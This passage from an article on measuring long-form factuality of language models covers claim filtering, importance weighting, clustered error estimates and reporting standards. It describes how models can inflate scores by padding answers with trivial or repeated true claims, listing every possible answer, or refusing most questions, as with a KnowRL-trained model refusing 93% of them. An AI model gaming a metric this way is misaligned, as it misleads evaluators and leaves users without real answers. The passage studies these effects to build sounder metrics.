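| Trivial | "Edda Vornholt was a person." | Could anyone have predicted the claim without reading the response? |
| Repeated | "Edda Vornholt worked as a hydrologist", after "Edda Vornholt was a hydrologist" | Does another claim in the list entail it? |
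| Irrelevant | "Kiel is a port on the Baltic Sea." | Does it help to answer the prompt? |

The claim about Kiel would pass the first two tests because it is informative and appears only once. Whether a claim is filler also depends on the prompt. "Edda Vornholt was a hydrologist" is useful to someone who asks who she was, but not to someone who asks for a biography of the hydrologist Edda Vornholt.

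Ordinary responses contain filler too. For each model that wrote at length, Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies. One model wrote that it had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, then described garden designers in general. VeriScore counted claims such as "Garden designers consider the soil type when designing gardens" as supported. In another biography, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims.

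### CORE: keep only informative claims

An early attempt to remove trivial and repeated claims came from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*. Their method works between the extractor and the verifier. It selects some of the extracted claims, and only those count towards precision. The selection has to meet two conditions:

- No selected claim may entail another.
- At least a set share of the selected claims must follow from the passage they came from, which limits the damage from extraction errors.

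Among all the selections that meet these conditions, CORE takes the one with the highest total informativeness. It measures the informativeness of a claim c by its surprisal given a list H of obvious facts:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

CORE measures how surprising a claim is given a set of obvious facts. For a biography, these might be that the subject is a person, exists, breathes and is famous. A claim that is certain given these facts has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal rises as the claim becomes harder to predict. A small language model estimates the claim's probability given each fact separately, and CORE uses the lowest resulting surprisal. CORE also drops claims that the obvious facts entail.

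The next table applies this to five claims about Vornholt, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Claim | Probability given H | Surprisal | Selected? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a person. | 1 | 0 | No | Supported |
| She was a scientist. | 0.05 | 3.0 | No | Supported |
| She was a hydrologist. | 0.001 | 6.9 | Yes | Supported |
| She was born in Kiel. | 0.002 | 6.2 | No | Supported |
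| She was born in Kiel in 1921. | 0.00002 | 10.8 | Yes | Unsupported |

CORE lowers precision from 4/5 to 1/2, because "hydrologist" entails "scientist" and the longer claim about her birth entails the shorter one. This removes the padding, but the response also gets no credit for the correct birthplace, because CORE kept it only in a claim with the wrong year.

CORE can also stop a model from earning credit by listing every possible answer. If a response says that a coin landed both heads and tails, an extractor may return the whole statement and each half. One of the halves must be true, so counting them separately gives a score of 50%. CORE selects the whole statement over its parts when its probability is lower than the product of their probabilities. An impossible combination always meets this condition, so the response scores zero.

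To test the method, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues wrote uninformative and repetitive summaries about five people and used a language model to produce many more in the same styles. They then tuned Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the results.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, tuned to be uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
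| Mistral, tuned to be repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, tuned to be uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, tuned to be repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher with uninformative text than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before repeating it can raise the score.

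In another experiment, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then padded the biographies with sentences from the tuned models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when CORE was used.

These tests show that CORE resists deliberate padding, but not that it makes the scores of ordinary text more accurate, because the researchers had no human judgments of which claims should count. On medical questions, CORE lowered the measured precision of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. That could mean the answers contained a lot of true filler, or that CORE discarded useful claims.

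Surprisal is also a poor measure of importance. The name of Vornholt's dog would be very hard to predict from the fact that she was a person, so CORE would give it a high weight. An optional relevance check can exclude claims from off-topic sentences, but readers of a biography might reasonably disagree about whether the dog is relevant.

The same measure can serve as a separate score. In *FrankenReport*, Jiang, Ramos and colleagues (2026) averaged surprisal over the claims in each section of long reports and presented this informativity score alongside a factuality score from SAFE. Informativity was 0.80 for the quickest drafts and 0.94 for the most thoroughly researched ones, while factuality was 0.60 and 0.75. Having both scores lets a reader tell whether a draft gained precision by making less informative claims.

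### VITAL: change one key fact

CORE removes filler but weights the remaining claims equally. An error in the one claim that answers the question may be the larger problem for a reader. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much such an error changes a score. They had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 queries from six datasets, then produce two altered versions of every answer, one omitting the most important piece of information and one falsifying it. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the falsified answer replaced "Apache" with "Sioux" where the tribe was first named.

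They then introduced VITAL, a set of measures that use importance labels. GPT-4o labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" for answering the query, regardless of whether the claim is true. Vital precision is the share of vital claims that are supported. Vital recall measures how many of the vital facts drawn from source documents appear in the response.

The researchers reported single-answer queries, such as who wrote a particular book, separately from open-ended ones, such as a request for a biography.

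| Queries | Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single-answer | Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Single-answer | Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | Vital precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Open-ended | Vital recall | 40.9% | 29.9% | 37.9% |

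On single-answer queries, falsifying the answer lowered FActScore, which counts all claims equally, by six points and vital precision, which counts only vital claims, by 24. Most of the difference comes from the number of claims each measure counts. The original answers contained 22.4 claims on average, of which 4.3 were vital, so one false vital claim lowers FActScore by about 4 points and vital precision by about 23.

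The vital claims were also less accurate in the original single-answer responses, where vital precision was almost ten points below FActScore. The background material therefore made the answers look more accurate than their central claims were. Vital claims may be harder for the verifier to check, which could explain some of the gap.

Neither precision measure penalized answers for missing the key fact, since an omission leaves no claim to check. On single-answer queries, FActScore rose by 0.2 points, while vital recall fell sharply because it checks answers against a list of what they should contain.

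Omissions are harder to detect in an individual response than in an average across responses. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues flagged any response that lacked at least one vital fact. On single-answer queries, this rule flagged 68% of responses with the key fact removed but also 54% of the originals. On open-ended queries the figures were 91% and 87%, so the flag barely distinguished the two groups.

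Falsified facts were easier to catch. Flagging responses with any unsupported vital claim caught 90% of falsified single-answer responses, but also flagged 45% of the originals. For open-ended queries, it flagged 74% of falsified responses and 53% of originals. Open-ended responses had more than eleven vital claims each, so a single change mattered less and there were more chances of an unrelated error.

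The test probably favours VITAL somewhat. GPT-4o both chose which fact to alter and labelled which claims were vital, so its labels are likely to match the altered facts more often than they would match a reader's priorities.

### What a relevance filter removes

Filtering out irrelevant claims is simpler than grading importance, because each claim needs only a yes-or-no judgment. Amatya and colleagues had a language model judge whether each claim that VeriScore extracted was relevant to the prompt. For the models that wrote at length, removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual instructions.

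Filtering also changed the models' ranking. On Alpaca-Fact, the model trained with FactGRPO had the highest precision before filtering (0.624) but tied for the lowest among the long-answer models afterwards (0.471). Neither figure differed significantly from the untrained model's, so the change is stronger evidence that the ranking is fragile than that either model is better.

The size of the drop depends on how the filter treats irrelevant claims. In the opening example, if the filter removes the ten trivial truths from the list, precision returns to 5/10, or 50%. If it gives them no credit but keeps them in the denominator, precision falls to 5/20, or 25%, which penalizes the answer for including filler.

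The published averages suggest that Amatya and colleagues used the second method. The untrained model made 29.4 claims per Alpaca-Fact response, and filtering out irrelevant claims reduced the number of supported ones from 19.9 to 15.9. That is a drop of about a fifth, and precision fell by about the same proportion, as it would if the denominator stayed the same. When all the claims are pooled, precision falls from 68% to 54%. It would have been at least 63% if the irrelevant claims had also been removed from the denominator.

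The filter also makes mistakes, nearly all of them by removing relevant claims. In the audit of 300 claims, both annotators judged relevance as well as support. Where they agreed on relevance, they judged 99% of the kept claims relevant, but also 45% of the removed ones. Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the drops in precision as an upper bound. If 45% of all removals were mistaken, the true drops would be about 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on Alpaca-Fact.

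This estimate is rough because it leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed. But the annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" whenever they were unsure, so the instructions did not favour counting filler as relevant. The result also fits the small check by Song and colleagues, who found that more than half of the claims that SAFE's relevance step removed were relevant.

People find relevance hard to judge as well. The two annotators agreed on whether a claim was relevant for 84% of the claims they both judged, and on whether the evidence supported it for 78%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only slightly higher for relevance (kappa of 0.54) than for support (0.50).

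### Nuggets and pyramids

Researchers in information retrieval and summarization faced the problem that some facts matter more than others well before language models wrote long answers. In 2003 Ellen Voorhees described an evaluation of question-answering systems at TREC, a series of retrieval competitions run by the US standards institute NIST. Assessors listed the facts, called nuggets, that a good answer could contain and marked each as "vital" or "okay". VITAL takes its term for important claims from this scheme.

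The pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced for summaries in 2004, weights content without asking anyone what is important. Several people summarize the same text, and content gets more weight when more of their summaries include it. The pyramid has a narrow top of content that everyone includes and a wide base of content that only one person includes. In 2006 Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman applied this idea to nuggets by combining several assessors' votes, which replaces the choice between "vital" and "okay" with a graded scale.

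Both methods build the list before anyone reads the response, whereas a claim decomposition pipeline takes its list from the response. A model can't add items to a nugget list by padding its answer, and a missing nugget counts against it. The disadvantage is that matching nuggets to answers by hand is laborious. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), this labour hindered the spread of the method, but language models now make it feasible to automate the matching while people still decide what to match.

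More recent work covers the matching more than the weights. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared a language model's judgments of whether an answer supported each nugget with those of NIST assessors. The two agreed substantially, though the model was stricter. The comparison used only one set of human labels, so it doesn't show whether the model and an assessor disagreed more than two assessors would.

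*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write research summaries, compared a language model's labels with the majority vote of human annotators, drawn from a pool of 11 doctoral students. The model agreed with the majority on 83.3% of the labels for nugget coverage but only 65.9% of the labels for whether a cited work was important. If the importance labels were split evenly, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and 65.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.32. The lower agreement on importance is a reason to test the weights separately from the verdicts, although these labels rated the importance of references, not claims.

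Current methods differ in how they assign importance. *Beyond Precision* (2026) scores each fact for salience and relevance, then weights recall by those scores. Others reuse the pyramid method or rely on rubrics that people write for each question.

### Are the weights themselves reliable?

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, used language models instead of people to build pyramids. Three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus, answer the same question, and software splits their answers into claims and merges the equivalent ones. A claim gets a weight of 4 if it appears in all three answers, 3 if it appears in two and 2 if it appears in only one. Weighted precision is the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims.

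With only three models, the weights can vary widely by chance. If each model has an even chance of mentioning Vornholt's thesis, two independent panels of three would produce the same count only 31% of the time. Claims that nearly every model mentions, or nearly none does, would have more stable weights.

False claims are a more basic difficulty. Suppose the answers from all three models correctly give a textbook as the reason for Vornholt's medal, but the response gives a flood barrier. The false claim matches nothing in the pyramid, so a strict comparison would give it little or no weight, even though the reason for the medal is evidently important. To weight the error properly, the software would have to match the two claims as answers to the same question. Ning and colleagues describe how they merge equivalent claims but not how they weight false ones.

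The study's weighted F1 score had a reported correlation of 0.70 with human ratings (p = 0.036). Two people rated answers to 50 questions. The p-value matches a correlation of 0.70 across nine points, and the study compared nine models, so the analysis probably used one average per model. With nine points, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The study gives no correlation for an unweighted score, so it doesn't show whether weighting improved the match with human ratings.

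Weighting also does not stop a model from achieving high precision by saying little. On LongFact, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest weighted precision of the nine models (0.91) but the lowest weighted recall (0.25).

GAMUT, the benchmark from Chen and colleagues, relies more on people. A language model researches each of its 1,813 questions and drafts a structured rubric, which human annotators then revise. Besides listing facts, the rubric can require, for example, any two of seven suitable dishes or the steps of a process in the right order. Fixed rules turn this structure into about 15 simple checks, each in one of three tiers.

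| Tier | Share of the score | Average number of checks | Share per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-Critical | 60% | 5.9 | 10.2% |
| Valuable | 30% | 5.8 | 5.2% |
| Context | 10% | 3.5 | 2.9% |

A check in the top tier therefore counts about three and a half times as much as one in the bottom tier. Fixing each tier's share also prevents a long list of minor checks from outweighing a few essential ones.

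Within a tier, a response gets 1 point for each check it meets, 0.5 for partly meeting it, 0 for missing it and −2 for contradicting it. A contradiction also counts as two checks in the denominator. If a response meets five of six checks and misses the last, it scores 5/6, or 0.83. If it contradicts the last, it scores (5 − 2)/(5 + 2), or 0.43. Factual precision also penalizes false claims, but it ignores omissions. On GAMUT, omissions were more common than contradictions. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29% of checks and contradicted 4%.

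A fixed rubric scores only what its checks cover, so naming a dish that isn't on the list or inventing a detail that no check covers neither raises nor lowers the score. GAMUT measures how much of a good answer a response contains, so it can't replace a check of everything the response says.

Chen and colleagues had three models grade all the answers. Two of these judges ranked the 14 tested models identically, and the third differed only by swapping adjacent models with similar scores. This agreement is good evidence that the verdicts are reliable, but it doesn't test the weights, because all three judges used the same rubrics and tiers. The tiers may also reflect the model that drafted them. A small in-house team revised the drafts because annotators from a general pool couldn't improve them, and people who start from a draft tend to keep much of it.

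The published tier scores allow a rough test of how much the weights matter. If each tier counts for a third, the leading model's score falls from 58.7% to about 54%, but the order of the 14 models barely changes. Qwen3-VL 235B moves ahead of GPT-4o, and Qwen3-VL 8B moves ahead of Llama 4 Scout. Models that cover more of the essential content mostly cover more of the background too.

We can express this more generally. Let w be the weight of a claim, and let s be 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if not. Then

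weighted precision = P + Cov(w, s)/mean(w)

Weighting claims by importance changes a score only when important claims are more or less accurate than unimportant ones. It changes a comparison between two models only when this accuracy gap differs between them. In the VITAL test, the researchers deliberately created such a gap by falsifying the key fact and leaving the rest alone. Padding also creates one, because filler is almost always true.

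### The case for equal weights

Counting every claim once is simple, and anyone with the list of labels can reproduce the result. A weighted score requires someone to decide what matters, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell who decided or how. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues leave open where numerical weights should come from, but suggest that the weights may depend on users' preferences and the topic. They also note that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or accomplishments.

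Readers differ in what they want. In a study by Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 100 people rated the overall quality of alternative drafts of report sections, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.43. Overall quality covers much more than the importance of facts, but the result suggests one set of weights won't suit everyone. A historian checking dates and a student who wants to know why Vornholt was famous could reasonably weight the same ten claims in opposite ways.

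Weighting can also make a score noisier. If only the vital claims count, the score for a single-answer response in the VITAL test is averaged over 4.3 claims instead of 22.4. If errors in different claims were independent, the random error in that score would be about 2.3 times as large. Mistakes in the importance labels would add to that error.

Equal weights aren't neutral, however. They count the name of Vornholt's dog as much as the reason for her medal, which few readers would accept. They also give more influence to any sentence that the extractor splits into many claims. The argument for equal weights is weakest when a question has one clear answer. Most people would agree that the number matters most in an answer to "How many planets are there?", and the VITAL results are strongest for questions of that type. For biographies and other open-ended prompts, the important claims are harder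 to identify and the measured benefit of weighting is much smaller.

Evaluators can easily justify removing exact repetitions, even from a score with equal weights, because it takes little judgment about which claims matter. They can also publish a separate score for each level of importance and let readers combine them. GAMUT reports such scores, and they show differences that are not visible in the combined score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Answer-Critical checks (59.4% to 55.8%) but lower on Valuable ones (43.9% to 47.2%).

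## When is a difference between two models larger than the measurement error?

The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes that claims are independent. Claims from the same response are not, so the formula can understate the measurement error. Suppose two models answer the same 500 prompts, every response yields 25 claims, and the models score 60% and 62% for factual precision. With 12,500 claims behind each score, the formula gives each a 95% margin of only 0.9 points, which makes the two-point lead look safer than it may be.

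### Errors cluster within responses

Errors cluster within responses because a model has much more information about some people than others, so its biographies vary in accuracy. They also cluster when a model confuses its subject with a namesake, or when a search returns nothing about an obscure person. After checking a few claims from a response, we can partly predict the labels of the rest, so each further claim adds less information than a claim from a new response would.

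The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the claims in a response are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different responses, and 1 if every claim in a response has the same label. With m claims per response, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 12,500 claims are equivalent to about 2,155 independent ones. The margin of error on a precision of 60% grows from 0.9 to 2.1 points. For the difference between two separately tested models, the margin is √2 times as large, or 2.9 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

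The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but it is not extreme. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.171 among responses to the same prompt. The responses were therefore equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the paper reports that its intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which can account for correlation between claims from the same response. To calculate one for pooled claims, evaluators add up the deviations of each response's claims from the overall average, square each response's total, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of claims. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the ordinary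 one.

If evaluators instead calculate one score per response and average those, the ordinary standard error of the 500 response scores already accounts for clustering within responses. Evaluators can also bootstrap whole responses, as *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, did for its performance figures. In that study, resampling smaller sections gave narrower intervals, though the bounds for recall moved by three points at most.

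Prompts can form clusters too. LongFact has an average of 60 prompts per topic, so a correlation of 0.02 within topics would more than double the variance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between closely ranked models on a multiple-choice test with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001, which still multiplied the variance by 1.88 (the design effect). For one pair of models the design effect was 31.5, because most of the gap between them came from a few subjects.

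These formulas also need enough data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the central limit theorem, including clustered ones, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For a claim decomposition pipeline, it is safer to count responses than claims, since 20 long responses can yield 500 claims and still be a small sample.

### Comparing models on the same prompts

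An obscure subject tends to lower both models' scores. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt removes this shared difficulty. If the standard errors of the two averages are SE₁ and SE₂, and r is the correlation between the models' scores across prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If r = 0.5, the margin of error in the opening example falls from 2.9 points to 2.1, which is still slightly more than the two-point lead.

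Amatya and colleagues needed a paired comparison to distinguish a model's gain from measurement error. They scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, and the results differed by 1.51 points of F1@100, with a 95% interval from −2.05 to +5.04. Their first, unpaired test of the released FactAlign model showed a gain of 2.72 points over the model it started from, which was well within that range. When they scored both models on the same 190 prompts in one session, the estimated gain was almost the same, at 2.68 points, but its interval was 1.28 to 4.15, which excludes zero.

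A model also writes a different response each time it gets a prompt, and averaging several responses reduces this noise by an amount that depends on the test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs on a coding benchmark. By the standard formula, averaging unlimited runs would remove 41% of the variance at a correlation of 0.59 and 5% at 0.95.

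Averaging repeated answers to each question helps more in paired comparisons, where much of the variation in difficulty has already cancelled out. Wang (2025) reports in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two typical models need a gap of 11 points for significance without pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. These tasks have short answers that are clearly right or wrong, so the gain may differ for long answers.

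### Errors that more prompts don't reduce

Testing more prompts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove bias from the extractor, verifier or evidence source, because the same ones are used for every response. If a verifier scores one model's writing style more harshly, adding prompts won't shrink that bias. In the earlier example, the less accurate model that copied its sources would still score higher after a million prompts.

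Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and which is now standard in educational testing, estimates how much each part of a measuring procedure contributes to the variation in scores. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies it to benchmarks on which language models grade other models' answers. Adapted to a claim pipeline, and leaving out some smaller terms, the error variance of a model's relative score is

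σ²(error) = σ²(model × prompt)/nₚ + σ²(model × extractor)/nₑ + σ²(model × verifier)/nᵥ + σ²(rest)/(nₚnₑnᵥnᵣ)

Each n is the number of prompts, extractors, verifiers or repeat runs. Each "model × something" term measures how much the gaps between models change from one prompt, extractor or verifier to another. The extractor and verifier terms aren't divided by the number of prompts, so adding prompts can't reduce the error below those terms. A difference between two models is significant if it exceeds about 1.96 × √(2σ²(error)).

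In the next table, we assume a single run and standard deviations of 20 points for model × prompt, 1 for model × extractor, 2 for model × verifier and 10 for the rest.

| Prompts | Extractors | Verifiers | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 6.8 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 points |

Adding one extractor and two verifiers reduces measurement error much more than using ten times as many prompts. If the interval left out the extractor and verifier terms, the first figure would be 2.8 points.

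Anand found a floor of this kind on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts. Under the benchmark's standard protocol, two judges with 30 prompts were as reliable as one judge with 77. A single judge could not reach a slightly higher standard of reliability with any number of prompts. These judges rated overall quality on a scale. The floor almost disappeared when they chose the better of two answers instead, so its height may differ for verifiers of factual claims.

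The margin of error should be wider for a published score than for a gap between two models, because a judge's general strictness doesn't cancel out of a single score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating on a safety benchmark, and disagreements between judges about particular items for another 16.7%. In Messing's safety and political examples, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding items makes confidence intervals based on ordinary standard errors more misleading, because they narrow around a value that depends on the judge.

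### A crossed design

To estimate these parts, researchers need a crossed design, in which every response goes through every combination of extractor and verifier. A pilot might look like this:

1. Have four models answer the same 50 prompts, which gives 200 responses.
2. Run three extractors twice on each response, which gives 1,200 lists of claims.
3. Have three verifiers label every list, using the same retrieved passages for each claim. This gives 3,600 scores and, at 25 claims per list, about 90,000 labels.
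4. Fit a mixed-effects model, a standard statistical method that splits the variation in the scores among models, prompts, extractors, verifiers, their interactions and repeat runs.

The repeat runs are needed to separate random noise from real disagreements between instruments, and each one has to generate a new reply. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeat calls in that study initially returned a stored copy of the earlier reply, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

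Testing three extractors or verifiers gives only a rough estimate of how much such tools vary in general, but that may be enough to show which source of error is largest. In Messing's safety example, using three prompt wordings and three judges halved the standard error at nine times the original cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, reduced the error by only a further 5% at 120 times the original cost.

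Evaluators usually have a reason for choosing Wikipedia or web search as the evidence source, so an average of results from the two would be hard to interpret. It makes more sense to repeat the comparison with each source and publish both results. Messing similarly recommends reporting the effect of such deliberate choices beside the main estimate.

Evaluators also have to decide whether their score describes only a fixed list of prompts or all the prompts that could have been on it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, show that these two kinds of accuracy need different estimates of uncertainty. An evaluator who cares only about the 500 prompts on the list can ignore the error from choosing them, but not the error from the extractor or verifier.

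### How scoring rules move the result

Some differences between published scores come from the choice of K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Suppose a response has 24 claims, of which 12 are supported. With K = 20, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.60 and F1@K is 0.55. With K = 12, recall is 1 and F1@K rises to 0.67.

K usually depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues calculated F1@K for the same biographies using the values of K that five groups of models would have produced. A group with several versions of FAITH, which gives very short answers, had a K of 5, and the untrained model scored 0.442. When K was set by a single model scored alone, it was 29, and the same responses scored 0.331.

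When one more run raised K from 20 to 23, the models' ranking stayed the same, but FactGRPO's only significant gain over the untrained model, on biographies after the relevance filter, was no longer significant. The researchers kept K at 20 so that one new run couldn't change every other model's score.

Papers also define K differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims, whereas *Only Say What You Know* describes VeriScore's K as the median number of *supported* claims. If every response had 24 claims and 12 were supported, F1@K would be 0.50 under the first definition and 0.67 under the second. Using a fixed, published K avoids this discrepancy, and a small table of scores at several values of K shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of K.

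How responses with no claims are scored makes a larger difference. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero, and FAITH scored 0.101 on general factual instructions. Leaving them out raised its score to 0.781. The ratio of the two scores implies that only about 13% of FAITH's responses contained any claims. The lower score counts responses with no claims as failures, and the higher one covers only the few that contained claims, so neither is much use without the share of responses that had no claims.

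Leaving out refusals can make a model look better even when it answers fewer questions correctly. In a test of 500 short questions, a model trained with another method, KnowRL, saw its accuracy rise from 2.0% to 5.7% among the questions it answered. But its refusals rose from 10% to 93% of all questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

Scores for the same model on the same named benchmark may not be comparable. Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact with prompts regenerated in 2026, which shifted an unchanged model's scores by about 19 points. They therefore compared models only within one evaluation.

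### Longer responses are less precise

A model's precision can also fall when it writes longer answers. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that when GPT-4o was asked for longer biographies, its precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500, as measured by the paper's evaluator, BAFE. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

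The researchers tested three explanations:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** They altered the facts in the first sentence and let the model continue. Precision in the first sentence dropped from 97% to 83%, but the rest of the biography was no less accurate than before (91.2%, against 90.8%).
- **A long preceding text makes the model less accurate.** They had the model write a section on the person's career after an earlier section of varying length. Precision in the career section stayed near 92.5%.
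- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

The results favour the last explanation and count against the suggestion by Min and colleagues that early errors do much to cause later ones. An unsupported claim was still slightly more likely immediately after another one, with a correlation of about 0.1. This figure can't serve as ρ in the design effect, because the calculation subtracts each response's average and so removes the differences between responses. All these tests used one model. Some of the decline may also occur because obscure facts are harder to confirm, as well as harder to remember.

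A four-point gap in precision between two models could be due entirely to length, if one wrote 100 words and the other 500. The best way to control for this is to request answers of several lengths from each model and compare precision where the models make similar numbers of supported claims. Cutting every response off after its first 15 claims is simpler, but it favours models that put the easy facts first.

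When answer lengths can't be adjusted, evaluators should report the number of supported claims alongside precision. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports both, along with how often a judge prefers the new model's answers. It counts supported claims instead of words because a model can lengthen an answer with false statements.

The FactAlign comparison is easy to interpret because both models made about 46 claims per response. The average number of unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and the number of supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4, so brevity can't explain the gain. If one model has higher precision but fewer supported claims than another, the choice between them depends on what readers need, and no statistical adjustment for length can settle it.

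### Checking only some of the claims

Repeating a comparison with more verifiers takes a lot of time and compute. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 calls and 100 seconds for a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. The calls include a search and a verification for every claim.

Claims from the same response are partly redundant, so evaluators can check a random sample of each response's claims with little loss of precision in the average. The table uses a factual precision of 60% and ρ = 0.2, as before.

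| Responses | Claims checked in each | Total checked | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 12,500 | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 2.6 points |
| 1,250 | 10 | 12,500 | 1.4 points |

Checking 10 claims instead of 25 cuts verification by 60% and adds only 0.2 points to the margin of error. If new responses are easy to generate, it is better still to use the freed capacity to check more of them. Jiang, Ramos and colleagues used SAFE to check up to 10 random claims per section in long reports and found that the factuality scores remained stable.

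The sample has to be random because the opening claims of a response tend to be the most accurate. The extractor must still process the whole text so that every claim can be counted and has a chance of being selected. If responses differ in length, a pooled score also has to weight each sample by the number of claims in the full response.

Sampling works less well for F1@K, because the number of supported claims becomes an estimate. Recall can't exceed 1, so when that number is near K, overestimates don't balance underestimates, and average recall comes out too low. A sample of 10 claims is also too small to judge a single response. If a response has 25 claims and a true precision of 60%, the estimate could easily be off by 20 points.

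### A reporting standard

A lead is convincing when its paired, clustered interval excludes zero and the same model stays ahead with a second extraction and a second verifier. If the lead disappears under another reasonable K or another rule for empty responses, the evaluators should say so. The table lists what evaluators would need to publish, with examples of work that has published at least part of it.

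| Part | What to publish | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, clustered intervals | The difference on shared prompts, with an interval from whole responses and the number of responses | Amatya and colleagues |
| Repeat extraction | Scores from at least two fresh runs, and the overlap between their claim lists | Amatya and colleagues, in part |
| Two verifiers | Both scores for every model, using the same claims and evidence | *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, for one system |
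| Human audit | Agreement between people, and the verifier's error rates for each model | Amatya and colleagues, in part; *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, in part |
| Claim counts | Average numbers of extracted and supported claims | Amatya and colleagues; Chen, Kulikov and colleagues for supported claims |
| Abstention rates | The share of refusals and of responses with no claims, and how each affects the score | Amatya and colleagues, for short questions |

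Amatya and colleagues come closest to meeting the whole standard. They resampled paired responses 10,000 times and corrected for multiple comparisons, because testing five methods on many measures will produce some statistically significant differences by chance. Although they repeated the extraction, their main results don't average over several runs or use a second claim verifier. They also trained each method only once, so their intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

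Their audit took at most one claim from any response, which avoids the clustering problem. With 300 claims, an agreement rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough for the pipeline as a whole, but 50 claims per model is too few to estimate each model's error rates well. The annotators saw only the retrieved evidence, whereas the length study let three people search the whole internet to check 786 facts, which is a better test of whether the labels match the truth. The audit in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tested the extractor rather than the labels.

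Jiang, Ramos and colleagues publish bootstrap intervals for the quality gains in their reports, but they resample individual sections, about 17 per report. If sections of the same report succeed or fail together, those intervals are too narrow. The GPT-6 Astra card doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test, so readers can't calculate an interval for it.

Many papers in the wider field omit even basic information about measurement error. Anand's audit of 628 papers found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation was run more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported any kind of uncertainty, depending on how the coders applied the definition.

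## Can measurement errors lead to wrong training decisions?

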